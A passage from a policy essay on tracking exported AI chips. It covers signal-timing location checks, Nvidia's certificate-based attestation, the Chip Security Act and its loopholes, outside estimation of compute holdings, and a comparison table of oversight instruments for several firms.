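Location checks test whether a chip is where a register lists it, and Congress has become interested in them because of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (CSET and Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia calls the known diversion insignificant. Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, have studied several ways to locate chips.

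The best-known way is to time a signal. As El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes it, reference servers around the world send a message to the chip and measure how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × reply time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A reply from Hangzhou, about 3,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 36 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply may only mean a poor connection.

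A tracking system also has to verify the chip's identity, because otherwise a smuggler could leave a cheap computer behind to respond in its place. Nvidia puts a digital certificate in each data-centre GPU during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). Its Fleet Intelligence software collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the certificate and sends them to Nvidia.

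The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the defence bill. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

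The act leaves a lot to the Commerce Department. The committee's version gives Commerce a year to require a security mechanism, which could be signal timing or periodic audits. It does not force chipmakers to add tracking technology or a remote off-switch, and the Commerce Secretary can waive parts of it, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that the text describes the audits as "periodic", not "random", so an owner who knew the date could move chips before the auditors came. That seems a fair criticism, though Commerce could choose surprise visits.

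The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's later actions support his account. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors' locations for US government audits.

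Cost is also a weaker objection than it appears. CSET concluded that signal timing was the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), and it is also the hardest to evade. But it only locates chips and cannot switch off stolen ones. Foster plans to propose a stricter system in 2027 that would require an advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting.

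Location checks would do little to reveal hardware like High-Flyer's. Its A100s were in Hangzhou legally, so even perfect tracking would have found them where they were supposed to be. The same is true of the H800s that trained V3, if they arrived while their sale was legal. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the act was a response to a congressional report on DeepSeek, but the act would have helped only with the chips DeepSeek allegedly obtained through smuggling. It also covers only exported chips, not any that Jane Street uses in the United States.

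The act could give officials some information about XTX, whose newest data centre is in Finland, if the company imports more American chips. It is best suited to neoclouds such as Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States over suspected chip smuggling, and says it complies with export law. Regular location reports would give investigators in such a case better evidence than invoices.

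### What outsiders can estimate

Governments can also estimate a firm's hardware from the outside, as researchers and journalists do. Sales figures work well for the largest buyers, because American listed companies must disclose when one customer accounts for at least a tenth of their revenue. High-Flyer's purchases were much too small to trigger this rule. Its Fire-Flyer 2 cluster cost about $138 million, including servers and network, when Nvidia's data-centre business brought in over $10 billion a year.

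Satellite images show large construction sites, cooling equipment and substations, so they are a good way to follow a site such as New Carlisle, which has more than 1,000 megawatts of computing hardware. Fire-Flyer 2 drew only about 3 megawatts, and its 1,250 servers would fit in a few hundred racks inside an ordinary commercial building that looked unremarkable from above. The local electricity company would have known that someone was using 3 megawatts day and night, but many factories do the same.

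Power use is also a poor guide to the number of chips. The 22.5 megawatts at XTX's building in Kajaani are enough for about 16,000 H100s. The same power would run 75,000 A100s at Fire-Flyer 2's 0.3 kilowatts per GPU. The chip counts differ almost fivefold, but the A100s' theoretical speed is only about 50% higher, at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s compared with 1.6 × 10^19 for the H100s. Uncertainty about the chip count therefore matters less to an outside analyst estimating what XTX could train.

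A bitcoin mine that becomes an AI site may draw as much power as before, so its electricity use would not reveal the change. New buildings and liquid-cooling equipment would be better evidence, and both can be seen in satellite images.

Trading firms' chips are harder to count than those of most owners. The firms are often private, have no customers who need to know about their hardware, and publish only rough figures in job advertisements. Rented chips could also be counted twice. For example, Jane Street's "tens of thousands" of GPUs may include some that CoreWeave counts in its own fleet. A satellite image of a rented site would show the building but not who uses the machines.

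Yet High-Flyer publicized its cluster, and an official could have learned nearly everything a cluster report would have contained from the firm's own publicity. The official would first have had to think of checking a hedge fund's website. A compulsory report would at least have put High-Flyer on the same list as Baidu and Alibaba, where the size of its cluster would have stood out.

### The four holdings compared

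This table shows what each instrument would have revealed if it had existed when the owner got the chips. "Yes" means a government would have learned of the holding, even if the holding was legal.

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | High-Flyer, 2021 | XTX | Jane Street's rented GPUs | A neocloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster reports under EO 14110 | revoked | no, 32 times too small and outside the US | no, 4 to 13 times too small and British | possibly, if on one site | only sites with over about 100,000 H100s |
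| Training thresholds (EU, California, New York) | in force, New York from January 2027 | no | no | no | no, they apply to its customers' models |
| 2024 proposal for American cloud companies | not final | no, owned its chips | no, owns its chips | no, American customer | foreign customers of American firms |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | in force | no, owned its chips | no, not Chinese | no, not Chinese | overseas sites serving Chinese companies above the limit |
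| Export-licence records | in force | no, needed no licence then | no, Britain and Finland need none | no, if the chips are in the US | sites in countries that need a licence |
| Location checks under the Chip Security Act | not yet law | location only, and it was legal | new imports | no, if the chips are in the US | overseas sites |
| Register of sales and resales | proposal only | yes | yes | only under the cloud company's name | yes |
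| Outside estimates | in use | yes, from its own website | roughly | contract values, not chip counts | yes, for large sites |
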